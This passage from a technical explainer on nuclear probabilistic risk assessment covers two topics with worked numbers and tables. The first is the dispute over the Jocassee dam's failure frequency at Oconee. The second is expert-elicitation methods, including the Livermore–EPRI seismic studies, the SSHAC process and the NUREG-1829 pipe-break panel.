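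For smaller breaks the record is somewhat more useful. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* (Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood, 2008) reports no small breaks in 574.5 reactor-years at boiling-water reactors, which gives a Jeffreys mean of 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The figure it derives from the expert panel is 4.1 × 10⁻⁴. The two are compatible, but this is a weak test, because the panel's rate implies only about a quarter of a break in that time.

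### Which dams are like the Jocassee dam?

An analyst can get more data by counting more plants, pipes or dams, provided that they are similar enough to be treated alike. A narrow reference class (the group whose record the analyst uses) resembles the case in question but contains few events. Widening the class adds events but may bring in things that are not comparable. A long dispute about a dam in South Carolina shows how much can depend on the choice of class.

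The Oconee nuclear plant lies downstream of the Jocassee dam, a 385-foot embankment of earth and rock completed in 1973. In the 1980s Duke, the power company that owns both, concluded that a flood from the dam would be 4.71 feet deep at the plant, and it built five-foot walls around the entrances to an emergency building that could keep the reactors safe if the flood disabled everything else. In 2006 the NRC cited Duke for leaving an opening in the building's flood protection for about two years. The seriousness of the opening depended on how often the dam would fail, and Duke appealed.

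Duke's estimate went back to a 1984 PRA of Oconee. According to *NRC Relicensing Crisis at Oconee Nuclear Station* (Mitman, 2021), the PRA's median estimates were 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year, depending on the period counted, and by 1995 Duke was using 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 77,000 years. Mitman worked on the NRC's estimate and, after retiring, wrote this history for two groups opposed to renewing Oconee's licences. The NRC's figure was 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year in 2007 and 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ in 2010, when it was about twenty times Duke's.

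The 1984 analysts selected dams by height, material and age, then left out failures caused by earthquakes, water flowing over the top, leaks along a pipe through the dam, and spillways collapsing in floods. These had caused most of the failures of dams in Jocassee's category. The analysts left out earthquakes and extreme rainfall because they considered them separately, and the other two because they thought Jocassee's design ruled them out. NRC staff replied in a draft notice to plant owners, *Underestimate of Dam Failure Frequency Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2009), that analysts should leave out a kind of failure only if it physically cannot happen.

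Staff also found an apparent mistake. According to the NRC's *Oconee Nuclear Station Standby Shutdown Facility (SSF) Flood Barrier Breach Violation*, a set of slides on the appeal, Duke had counted the operating years of other types of dam but not those dams' failures, which lowers the estimated failure rate for any dam.

The NRC's 2010 figure comes from *Generic Failure Rate Evaluation for Jocassee Dam*, by Vail, Ferrante and Mitman (2010). They began with 13 failures of American dams made wholly or partly of rockfill and more than 50 feet high. They dropped failures before 1900 and those during or soon after construction, which left six. Six failures in 21,490 dam-years is a rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ per dam-year, or one failure in about 3,600 dam-years.

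Their count also has a mismatch, but in the opposite direction from Duke's. It includes failures of mixed earth and rockfill dams, but counts dam-years only for dams listed purely as rockfill. Vail and colleagues explained that the databases classify dams inconsistently. Still, two of the four failures since 1940 were of mixed dams, and excluding them lowers the rate for that period from 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. One of those two dams held mining waste. In the later paper *Uncertainty Analysis for Large Dam Failure Frequencies Based on Historical Data*, Ferrante, Bensi and Mitman put mining-waste dams in a separate class because they are usually built to lower standards.

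Other choices of class give these results:

| Dams counted | Failures | Dam-years | Failures per dam-year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockfill, over 50 feet, since 1900 | 6 | 21,490 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | Vail and colleagues |
| All large dams, since 1900 | 84 | 260,960 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | Vail and colleagues |
| Rockfill, and earthen since 1940, over 50 feet | 25 | 132,890 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | NRC |
| All types over 40 feet, built 1960–1980 | 33 | 240,332 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | Ferrante and colleagues |
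| All types, 250 feet or higher | 1 | 12,036 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | Ferrante and colleagues |

The results differ by a factor of about four, and the lowest is six times Duke's figure. That lowest result rests on a single failure, and Ferrante and colleagues warn that dividing the data finely can produce artificially low rates. So the gap between Duke and the NRC came more from which failures each side thought relevant than from the type or size of dam. If Duke's figure were right for the whole rockfill class, the chance of six or more failures in 21,490 dam-years would be about one in two million. An analyst would have to discard all six failures to get near Duke's figure from this record. The Jeffreys mean would then be 2.3 × 10⁻⁵.

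Vail and colleagues also did a full Bayesian calculation. They used the average rate for all large dams as the mean of their prior, but weighted it as if it came from less than one failure in 2,589 dam-years, about a hundredth of the real record for those dams. The rockfill data therefore largely determined the result, a mean of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ with a 90 percent range from 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.8 × 10⁻⁴. This range is too narrow for Jocassee because it allows for chance in the number of failures but not for doubt about which class of dams to use. It excludes the rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ for very high dams.

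Duke had a reasonable argument that its dam was better than average. The NRC's *Jocassee Overtopping Notes* record that cameras monitor the water level, that inspectors check the gates weekly, and that water would go over the spillway before it went over the dam. Staff found little seepage. Mitman reports that in 2016, after more detailed studies, the staff agreed that neither an earthquake nor overtopping was a reasonable cause of failure to consider for Jocassee, which supports two of the exclusions made in 1984. They still thought a failure without an outside cause was unlikely but reasonable to consider. In 2008 Duke had called such a failure "not credible", citing the dam's design, construction and inspections.

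It is hard to turn "better than average" into a number. The databases don't record how well each dam was built or maintained, so Vail and colleagues could not tell whether Jocassee was better than average, let alone twenty times better. In *Draft IN on Dam Failure Rates* (Philip and Ferrante, 2010), a later version of the notice, staff concluded that history alone may not justify generic rates much below 10⁻⁴, and that anyone using a particular figure should give technical reasons for it. It seems right to put the burden of proof on whoever uses the figure. Other plant owners had meanwhile borrowed the Oconee figure for their own sites, directly or indirectly, according to an NRC briefing (2011), although it had been tailored to one dam.

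The choice also mattered for the safety goal. In 1995 Duke calculated that failures of the dam without an outside cause added 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ a year to Oconee's CDF. With the NRC's frequency and the rest of the calculation unchanged, they add 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the limit of 10⁻⁴ for the whole plant. The NRC later dealt with the flood risk mainly by asking for better protection, and in 2025 it renewed Oconee's licences for another twenty years.

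### Turning near-misses into evidence

A record with no accidents may still contain events that came close to one. In 1979, after the Lewis review, the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to learn from such events. Analysts enter an event into a PRA model of the plant where it happened and calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage.

Take again the plant with two diesel generators, each of which fails to start with probability 0.03, and a crew that fails one time in ten to restore power before the batteries run down. Suppose that the plant loses its outside supply and one generator fails, but the other starts. The analysts set the first generator to "failed". They leave the second at its usual probability, because it could have failed too. The conditional core damage probability is then

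0.03 × 0.1 = 3 × 10⁻³

They can also score a fault that an inspector finds before anything goes wrong. Suppose that one generator was broken for a month, during which the outside supply held. With both generators in order, a loss of supply leads to core damage with a probability of about 10⁻⁴, and with one broken the probability is 3 × 10⁻³. At 0.05 losses of supply a year, the month added

(0.05 / 12) × (0.003 − 0.0001) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵

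to the probability of core damage. The programme counts anything above 10⁻⁶ as a precursor and anything above 10⁻³ as a significant one.

Adding up a year's scores and dividing by the reactor-years gives a rough index of core damage frequency based on many events instead of none. But the index overestimates the frequency. If the two generators fail independently, both fail in 0.09 percent of power losses. Their scores average 0.35 percent over all power losses, nearly four times as much, because the method counts failures that might have happened as well as those that did. The index is therefore better for following trends than for estimating the frequency.

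The method needs plants to report their faults reliably and a model that links each fault to an accident. A simple count of close calls is much less informative. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), which is critical of the NRC's enforcement, counts 14 "near-misses" at American plants in 2012, events that raised the chance of a meltdown at least tenfold. At a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁵, a tenfold rise adds about 9 × 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage if it lasts a year, but only 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ if it lasts a day.

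When no event has yet tested a fault, its score also depends on the model's initiating-event frequency, so experts who dispute that frequency will dispute the score. The opening at Oconee was such a fault, although the NRC judged it under its inspection programme. Staff first estimated that it had raised the plant's CDF by 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ a year. When they reviewed the dam's failure rate during the appeal, they concluded that the right classification could range from "white", the second-lowest of the NRC's four grades, to "red", the highest. They kept it at white, partly on the qualitative ground that the opening had weakened the plant's only protection against such a flood.

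## Eliciting judgements from experts: the earthquake dispute and the procedure it produced

When historical records cannot settle a frequency, regulators have to ask experts, and the answers depend partly on how they ask. The NRC learned this in the 1980s, when two large studies of the earthquake hazard at the same reactors gave very different results. The dispute led to a detailed procedure for consulting experts, which analysts in several countries now use for earthquakes and some other hazards.

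### Two studies of the same sites

In 1886 a major earthquake struck Charleston, South Carolina. In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the NRC that one like it might happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard, and suggested estimating the probability at individual reactor sites. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to do this. It also asked the power industry for an independent study, which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) carried out. Livermore and EPRI both published their main results in 1989.

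Each study produced a hazard curve for every site, which gives the expected number of times a year that the ground shakes harder than any given amount. A PRA takes its initiating-event frequencies for earthquakes from this curve. Analysts need two sets of judgements to calculate it: where earthquakes start and how often, and how strongly an earthquake of a given size shakes the ground some distance away. Livermore and EPRI gathered these judgements differently, as Sobel describes in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (1994), an NRC report:

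| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for by | NRC | Power companies |
| Reactor sites | 69 | 56 |
| Where and how often earthquakes start | 11 experts, answering separately | 6 teams of earth scientists |
| How strongly the ground shakes | 5 experts, each weighting several models | One group of analysts, weighting three models |

The two studies ranked the sites in much the same order. Hanks (1997), in *Imperfect science*, reports that their medians generally agreed but that Livermore's means were a hundred or more times higher than EPRI's at several sites. Even the medians agreed only roughly. The National Research Council, a scientific advisory body separate from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed the episode in 1997 and plotted the curves for three sites. Livermore's median was well above EPRI's at two of them.

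If two lognormal distributions have the same median but error factors of 5 and 190, the second has a mean 100 times larger. This difference mattered in practice because the NRC's safety goals use means, and its staff later had to decide whether to use the mean or the median for earthquake design.

### Why the means differed

Livermore compared the two studies in 1987 and found three technical differences. The studies had counted earthquakes down to different minimum magnitudes and used different ground-motion models, and only Livermore had corrected for the soil at each site. The National Research Council pointed out that these differences explained why the calculations gave different answers, but not why competent scientists with much the same data had chosen such different inputs.

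One cause was the influence that a single expert can have on an average. One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts preferred a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models did. Livermore paired every earthquake-source expert with every ground-motion expert, making 55 pairs, so with equal weights this one expert's views entered a fifth of the results. Suppose that the models of four experts imply damaging shaking at some site 10⁻⁵ times a year, and the fifth expert's model implies 10⁻³. The median is 10⁻⁵, but the mean is

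(4 × 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³) / 5 = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year

or 21 times the figure that four of the five experts would give. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, warn that such an average can be an answer that no one, including the outlying expert, thinks representative of the field. EPRI avoided the problem by having a single group choose the models, but its result then depended heavily on that group's choice.

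The way Livermore asked about uncertainty also raised its means. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes happen in a region with a straight line,

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

where N is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude m or more. In the 1980s Livermore sent its experts questionnaires asking for *a* and *b*, and for the uncertainty in each. The trouble is that *a* and *b* are related. The line has to pass close to the many small earthquakes on record, so a high *a* has to go with a high *b*.

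Suppose an expert's best estimates are *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, which fit the record of small earthquakes. The region then has an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every 10 years on average, and one of magnitude 7 or more every 10,000 years. The expert might also think that *a* could be as high as 3.3 and *b* as low as 0.8. Together, these values give a magnitude 7 earthquake every 200 years, fifty times as often. But they also give more than one magnitude 4 earthquake every year, about thirteen times the recorded rate. If *b* is 0.8, *a* must be 2.2 to fit the small earthquakes. The magnitude 7 earthquake then comes every 2,500 years, only four times as often as in the best estimate. An analyst who ignores the link between *a* and *b* therefore includes some very high frequencies that the expert would reject on seeing them, and these raise the mean considerably.

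In 1992 and 1993 Livermore consulted its experts again, this time in interviews. Its staff gave each source expert the earthquake record and curves drawn from the expert's own earlier answers, and asked how many earthquakes to expect at magnitude 3.75 and at a magnitude three-quarters of the way from there to the largest possible (about 6.2, if the largest is 7). They checked the new answers against the record. The ground-motion experts first met to discuss recent research. They then estimated the shaking in particular cases, such as a magnitude 5 earthquake 10 kilometres away, instead of weighting models.

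The mean frequency of shaking above 0.2g (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity) fell by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site. Sobel found that the new source estimates accounted for a factor of about 5 and the new ground-motion estimates for a factor of 1 to 10. The source experts had hardly changed their preferred values, but the uncertainty around those values had shrunk considerably, and that was enough to lower the means.

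The National Research Council concluded that the underlying cause of the dispute was the way Livermore had questioned its experts, and that correcting this had reduced the differences from orders of magnitude to small factors. Budnitz and colleagues write more cautiously that no completely satisfactory explanation emerged. Their caution seems right. Livermore's second round shows that better questions can change a mean by a factor of 5 to 30, but it did not cover EPRI's methods. The largest remaining gaps were at sites with few earthquakes and at sites on soil, which the two studies had originally treated differently.

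The best evidence that the second round corrected an error is that Livermore checked the new answers against recorded earthquakes. The new agreement with EPRI does not prove that either study was right, because by then everyone knew that Livermore's high means had caused trouble.

### Describing a field instead of counting votes

In 1993 the NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review of the first PRA, chaired it. Some sponsors wanted the committee to resolve the dispute, but it decided that a better procedure for future studies would be more useful.

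The committee's central idea is to treat a panel of experts as a sample of a much larger group of scientists, rather than as a set of voters. Under the SSHAC process, the organisers try to work out what that whole group would conclude if its members had all studied the same evidence and argued about it. The committee called this the "center, the body, and the range" of the field's interpretations. The centre is roughly where the best-supported values lie, the body is how belief is spread around them, and the range extends to the most extreme values someone could still defend.

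An expert in one earlier study was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale could happen throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five experts with equal weights, this opinion gets a weight of one fifth. But the expert might readily admit to being the only one of a hundred specialists who holds it, and a fair description of the field would then give it a weight of one hundredth. In the ground-motion example above, reducing the fifth expert's weight to one hundredth and sharing the rest among the other four lowers the mean from 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, half of which still comes from the fifth expert.

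Experts can also agree on a description of their field when they disagree about the science. In the committee's trial workshops on ground motion, participants named different models when asked to choose a single one to use, but gave very similar answers when asked to spread weights across all the models. One participant called the extent of the agreement "astonishing".

Giving less weight to an unusual opinion is risky because it may be correct. The committee reserved the term "outlier" for an expert whose view is far from the rest and who cannot support it with data or reasoning. But the organisers and the other panel members, who already disagree with the expert, judge that support. The expert can at least argue the case to them and to the peer reviewers.

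The committee also advised organisers not to bother reducing an expert's weight when doing so would make little difference to the result. This is sensible for any one study, but an unusually low estimate seldom has much effect on a mean, so organisers will mostly reduce the weight of high estimates. Over many studies, that would tend to lower the calculated risk.

### What the committee took from NUREG-1150

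NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 study of severe accidents at five American reactors, was a precursor to the SSHAC process. (NUREG is the prefix for NRC technical reports.) Its analysts used panels of experts for questions that nobody could settle by experiment, such as how much pressure would burst a containment building. They worked in seven steps: choose the questions, choose the experts, discuss and refine the questions, train the experts in probability, elicit their judgements, analyse and combine them, and document everything. They gave each expert's probability distribution the same weight.

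The experts did not always understand the question in the same way. For the containment at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, each expert divided probability among five possible bursting pressures. The panel then discussed whether these probabilities expressed ignorance of a single true bursting pressure (epistemic uncertainty) or chance variation in the pressure (aleatory uncertainty). It eventually decided that the chance variation was small and left it out. Without this discussion, two experts with identical views of the building could have given different distributions. Budnitz and colleagues note that misunderstandings of the problem also caused much of the apparent disagreement in a European series of test exercises.

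The committee kept the seven steps but called for much more discussion among the experts and dropped the fixed rule of equal weights. In its example, two experts give different distributions because one finds a piece of evidence convincing and the other thinks it irrelevant. Averaging the two equally leaves out their reasons. Someone who has studied both arguments might conclude that the evidence is probably irrelevant to very low values but cannot be dismissed for moderate ones, and draw a third curve. The two experts then criticise this curve, and the organisers publish all three curves with the reasons. The committee still expected equal weights to be suitable in most cases, provided the experts had first seen the same evidence and heard each other's arguments.

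### Choosing a level of study

A full panel is too expensive for most questions, so the committee defined four levels of study. At every level, an integrator produces the final distribution and takes responsibility for it.

| Level | What happens | Who evaluates the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The integrator reads the published research and draws on experience | The integrator |
| 2 | The integrator also questions the researchers behind competing views | The integrator |
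| 3 | The integrator also brings these researchers together to debate in workshops | The integrator, usually a team |
| 4 | A facilitator organises a panel, whose members each provide distributions, and then integrates them | Each member of the panel |

The committee illustrated the levels with an imaginary bridge in southern Illinois. At Level 1, an engineer would review earlier earthquake studies of the area. At Level 2, the engineer would also telephone a geologist who believes large earthquakes strike the nearby Wabash Valley every 250 to 500 years, and ask how the geologist dated them and what other researchers think. If the bridge were the largest suspension bridge in the Midwest and federal money depended on the answer, the sponsor might pay for Level 3 workshops on these prehistoric earthquakes and leave everything else at Level 1.

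The choice of level therefore depends on how much the question affects the result, how complex it is and how strongly experts disagree about it. Money, deadlines, the regulator's concerns and public perceptions also matter. A higher level does not guarantee a better answer. The committee thought a larger study was more likely to capture the full range of opinion, but it saw nothing inherently wrong with a modest study by a single contractor.

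NRC staff took part in a Level 2 study of how local ground conditions change the shaking at a site. The NRC says American plant owners used Level 3 studies of both earthquake sources and ground motion for the much larger job of re-evaluating earthquake hazards after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

### How a Level 3 study works

Participants have distinct roles. A resource expert knows a particular set of data, such as the faults near the site. A proponent argues for one model or theory. An evaluator considers all the competing models and judges how credible each one is, and an integrator turns those judgements into a distribution. At Level 3, one team both evaluates and integrates. A person can change roles during a study, but everyone should know which role that person has at any moment. Otherwise a scientist who has defended a theory for twenty years may present its conclusions as a neutral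 assessment of the field.

The study begins with a plan and a common database, and then has three workshops. The current guidance, the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), also known as NUREG-2213, sets them out in this order:

1. Resource experts present the available data, and the participants identify the questions that matter most to the result.
2. Proponents present alternative models and challenge each other's, while the team asks questions.
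3. The team presents a preliminary model and calculations that show which of its judgements have the most effect on the result.

Between the second and third workshops, the team holds working meetings to build the model. The model is usually a logic tree, a diagram that branches wherever there is a choice between models or values, with a weight on each branch. After the third workshop, the team revises the model, calculates the final hazard curves and documents its reasons. Seeing preliminary results is particularly useful because experts may not realise what their answers imply. If Livermore's source experts had seen how many small earthquakes some combinations of *a* and *b* implied, they could have ruled out those combinations in the first round.

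A panel of peer reviewers follows the study from the start. Budnitz and colleagues call this participatory review and contrast it with late-stage review, in which the reviewers see only a nearly finished report. They call late-stage review a gamble because a serious mistake could mean redoing much of the work. Participatory reviewers can catch such a mistake early, but may lose some objectivity as they become involved in the project. The reviewers must check both the science and the procedure. It is easier to postpone reviewing the science than the procedure, because nobody can rerun a badly handled workshop with experts who have already heard each other's answers.

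A Level 4 study adds a panel of evaluators. Each evaluator gives one distribution for their own view and a second estimating the view of the whole informed field. An expert might, for example, give an estimate lower than most people's and defend it. If all the evaluators think the panel leans one way, the facilitator can correct for that.

The organisers of such a panel need rules for removing people from it. The earthquake study for Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, allowed its organisers to remove an expert who promoted one theory to the exclusion of all others, repeatedly arrived unprepared, or became hostile to the other participants.

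### Criticism and revision

In a 1997 review, the National Research Council approved of the use of a facilitator and the clear separation of proponents from evaluators. But the reviewers found the committee's guidance long, difficult, and written for people who already knew the methods. It gave the impression that success depended on using the most elaborate level, and offered little help to anyone who needed something simpler. The reviewers also found that the committee had not explained in enough detail how it drew its lessons from earlier studies. They considered some of its statistical procedures more sophisticated than the data justified, and thought that combining opinions by judgement could be at least as valid as using its formulas. They also doubted that experts could assess what their whole field thinks.

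Later revisions dealt with several of these points. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) reports lessons from real studies, gathered at workshops attended by about forty scientists and engineers, including four members of the original committee. The NRC turned this kind of experience into practical instructions, especially for Level 3, in *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012), or NUREG-2117. It also asked for fuller documentation, so that later analysts could test new data against an existing model instead of starting again. NUREG-2213 added guidance for Levels 1 and 2 and stricter rules for deciding when a study needs updating. By then analysts had used the process in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan.

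By 2018 the NRC had also changed the aim, asking for the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations" rather than of the informed community's views. This makes the integrator's task more realistic, because an integrator can show in writing that data support a model but can only guess what hundreds of absent colleagues would think of it. The complaint about excessive sophistication has been harder to answer. Both the 2012 and the 2018 guidelines include a section on avoiding logic trees that grow too large.

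### Smaller questions

Most disputed numbers in a PRA do not justify three workshops. In 2024, after testing drafts in three pilot projects, NRC staff published more general advice, *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (NUREG-2255). Staff had previously had to adapt guidance written for earthquakes or nuclear waste. The new guidance covers any technical question, quantitative or qualitative. It describes the aim of elicitation as representing the technical community's views, as the committee did in 1997.

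The guidance sets out ten steps. The organisers define the question, form a panel and write a plan. They assemble the data, refine the question with the experts and train them, then elicit the judgements, integrate them and document the results. Participatory review, the tenth step, runs throughout. A table helps the organisers match the amount of work to the question, and other parts give advice on tired experts, absent experts and social pressure. NRC staff have left further guidance on using the table and on weighting experts to future work, so the advice is least complete on how far an organiser can safely cut the process down.

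In *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024) tried an earlier version on a small question. The NRC was evaluating its own method for analysing human error, and wanted advice on estimating the probability that operators in an emergency would need more time for a task than they have before damage occurs. Four NRC specialists and two from industry met online for two and a half hours, and two more people from industry contributed by email. The experts received about seven pages of material beforehand. Coles and colleagues concluded that this small extra effort had brought the advantages of a structured process.

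The trial's cost is encouraging, but the trial does not show that a short process can settle a disputed frequency. The experts discussed good practice and gave no numbers, so nobody had to combine conflicting estimates or decide how wide a range should be. Four of the six people in the workshop also worked for the agency whose method was under evaluation. The guidance asks experts to speak for themselves and not for their employers. A participatory review panel would have been useful for checking that they did, but the budget did not cover one.

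### How elicitation goes wrong

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first number one sees and adjust it too little. Answers that cluster around a figure in the preparatory material are a likely sign of it. Livermore's second round was open to anchoring because the source experts received curves drawn from their own earlier answers. They then kept nearly the same preferred values, which they might have done because those values were sound or because they had anchored on them. Livermore could have learned more by showing some experts the earthquake record first and their old answers only later.

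Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow. Normally one could check this by counting how often the true value falls outside their ranges, but nobody will soon observe the true frequency of a once-in-100,000-year earthquake. Budnitz and colleagues recommend comparing each expert's range with the spread of the panel's estimates. Suppose five experts' best estimates span a factor of 100, but each expert is sure of being right to within a factor of 3. They cannot all be right, so the facilitator should ask each expert why they consider the other estimates nearly impossible. The committee also wanted facilitators to question experts whose ranges were far wider than the panel's spread. It recommended warning experts about these biases during training, though only "in the hope" that this would reduce them.

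A dominant person can sway a group without adding evidence. The organisers should suspect this if estimates converge on one person's figure during a meeting while the reasons people give stay the same. They can detect this convergence only if they recorded each person's estimate privately beforehand. Detecting it is harder at Level 3, where the team builds a single model together and there may be no separate estimates to compare.

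Agreement is also weaker evidence when the experts have all used the same data. Budnitz and colleagues thought it virtually impossible for experts in one field to be fully independent, so they recommended giving all of them the same data and models. Weighting the experts equally is then fairer, but an error in a shared earthquake catalogue can affect every estimate. Analysts can check for this by changing or removing a dataset and seeing how many estimates move together. The committee similarly warned that in regions with only one or two ground-motion equations, a close match between equations does not show that the uncertainty is small.

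Finally, the full process is slow and expensive. The Level 3 model of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States took four years and cost $7 million, according to Power Magazine. That is affordable when many reactors share the model, and the National Research Council suggested in 1997 that a standard ground-motion model for the eastern states would avoid repeating the work for every site. When a question affects only one plant, the high cost will probably lead the organisers to omit the peer review, merge the workshops, or keep using an old study after new data have appeared.

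## Combining estimates that differ by orders of magnitude: the pipe-break study

An elicitation usually ends with several experts' estimates, but a regulator needs one number to compare with a limit. Suppose that three experts put the frequency of a large pipe break at 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Their geometric mean, the cube root of the product, is

(10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴)^(1/3) = 10⁻⁶

and their arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is

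(10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴) / 3 = 3.4 × 10⁻⁵

If the limit is 10⁻⁵, the plant passes comfortably with the geometric mean and fails with the arithmetic mean. Lewis and colleagues had objected to the same arbitrary choice of mean in the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for control rods.

The best-documented case is the NRC's study of pipe breaks, *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008), usually called NUREG-1829. US rules required emergency cooling systems to cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor system, and the NRC wanted to know whether it could safely base the requirement on a smaller break.

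### How the panel produced its numbers

The study team first tested its questions on NRC staff. It then collected 55 names, approached 25 people and chose 12, including specialists from reactor makers, a power company, research laboratories and the European regulatory community. Each had at least 25 years of relevant experience.

The panel defined six categories of break by how fast water would escape, from more than 100 to more than 500,000 gallons a minute. In a pressurized-water reactor, these correspond to openings from half an inch to 31 inches across. Each category includes all larger breaks. The panel considered pipes and other parts that hold pressure, such as the reactor vessel, in an average plant run according to regulations. It left out breaks caused by earthquakes, falling loads and stuck valves, so the results do not give the total frequency of loss-of-coolant accidents.

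The team believed that people are better at comparing frequencies than at estimating tiny ones directly, so it gave the panel base cases for comparison, including five sets of pipes under specified conditions. Four panellists calculated frequencies for these pipes, two from operating experience and two with fracture mechanics. William Galyean of the Idaho laboratory, for example, counted no LOCAs in 2,647 American reactor-years. He treated this as half an event, which gave a frequency of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ a year. He divided that frequency among the parts of the plant according to where cracks and leaks had appeared, then assumed that breaks became about three times rarer with each step up in size.

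Each panellist estimated how much more or less often other parts would break than a base case. For each ratio they gave a middle value and two bounds, which the team treated as the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles. Suppose that the base case is 10⁻⁷ a year, with an error factor of 3, and that a panellist thinks another pipe breaks five times as often, with bounds of 1 and 25. The median for that pipe is 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the two uncertainties are independent, the combined error factor (EF) follows from

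ln(EF) = √[(ln 3)² + (ln 5)²] = 1.95

which makes it about 7. The team added up such results to get each panellist's total for a plant.

Panellists were free to ignore the base cases, and some did. Those who used them mostly chose the ones based on operating experience, so several final estimates share a starting point that one or two colleagues supplied.

The team interviewed each panellist alone for a day to prevent colleagues from influencing the numbers. Panellists had to give reasons for their answers and could revise them afterwards, including after a meeting at which the team presented preliminary results. Panellists discussed the technical issues as a group but never each other's answers, so they had less opportunity to challenge one another than the SSHAC process provides. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, thought the interviews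 sound but suggested that more discussion might have made the experts more consistent. He conceded that research on group discussion is contradictory. Some researchers recommend it, while others prefer to average the estimates of people who have never talked to each other.

The means also depended on the tail of each distribution above the upper bound, which nobody had described. Some panellists gave upper bounds as much as 1,000 times their middle values. A lognormal distribution with that ratio, called an error factor, of 1,000 has a mean 6,747 times its median, far above the upper bound. To reduce this effect, the team cut off each distribution at the 99.9th percentile when calculating means. At an error factor of 1,000, this lowers the mean about fivefold, and cutting at the 98th percentile instead would lower it by a further factor of more than five.

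### Correcting for overconfidence

Before the elicitation, the panellists and some of the study team practised on questions with known answers, such as how many American men were 65 or older and how many of them had arthritis or diabetes. They gave ranges that were meant to contain the true answer 90 percent of the time. The ranges contained it 82 percent of the time for the population question, 61 percent for the rates of illness, and just over 70 percent for ratios between the rates at different ages. Because people did better on ratios than on the rates themselves, the exercise gave some support to the decision to ask for ratios.

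The study team considered treating all the panellists' 90 percent ranges as 50 percent ranges. This correction turns an error factor of 10 into 275, and raises the mean of an untruncated lognormal distribution from 2.7 times the median to about 340 times. For breaks wider than 3 inches in pressurized-water reactors, it pushed six of nine panellists' means above 10⁻³ a year and three above 10⁻². At 10⁻² a year, a fleet of a hundred reactors would average one such break a year. The team rejected the correction because neither the operating record nor the panellists' reasoning supported such figures.

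Instead, the study calculated the geometric mean of the panellists' error factors for each size of break and raised only the error factors below that average to match it. For breaks wider than 14 inches in pressurized-water reactors, this increased the group's mean from 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ a year and its 95th percentile from 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. The median stayed at 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. For other sizes and for boiling-water reactors, the means and 95th percentiles rose by at most slightly more than a factor of two.

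This corrects panellists who are more confident than their colleagues, but it does little if the whole panel is overconfident. Brothers doubted that any correction was needed, because asking for ratios may reduce overconfidence and because engineers who misjudge illness statistics may still judge pipes well. That is possible, but the team defended its use of group estimates partly by likening pipe-break questions to almanac questions, since both ask people to go well beyond what they know. If the comparison is good enough to justify trusting the group's estimate, it is also a reason to expect the same overconfidence on both kinds of question.

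After the correction, the group results for pressurized-water reactors, pooled by geometric mean, were:

| Break wider than | Median (per year) | Mean (per year) | 95th percentile (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻² |
| 1⅝ inches | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 3 inches | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 inches | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
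| 14 inches | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 31 inches | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

### How far apart the panellists were

The panellists largely agreed about what makes pipes fail. Nearly all of them thought welds were the most likely place for a failure, and most thought a small pipe was more likely to break completely than a large pipe was to develop a hole of the same size. They disagreed when they turned these views into numbers.

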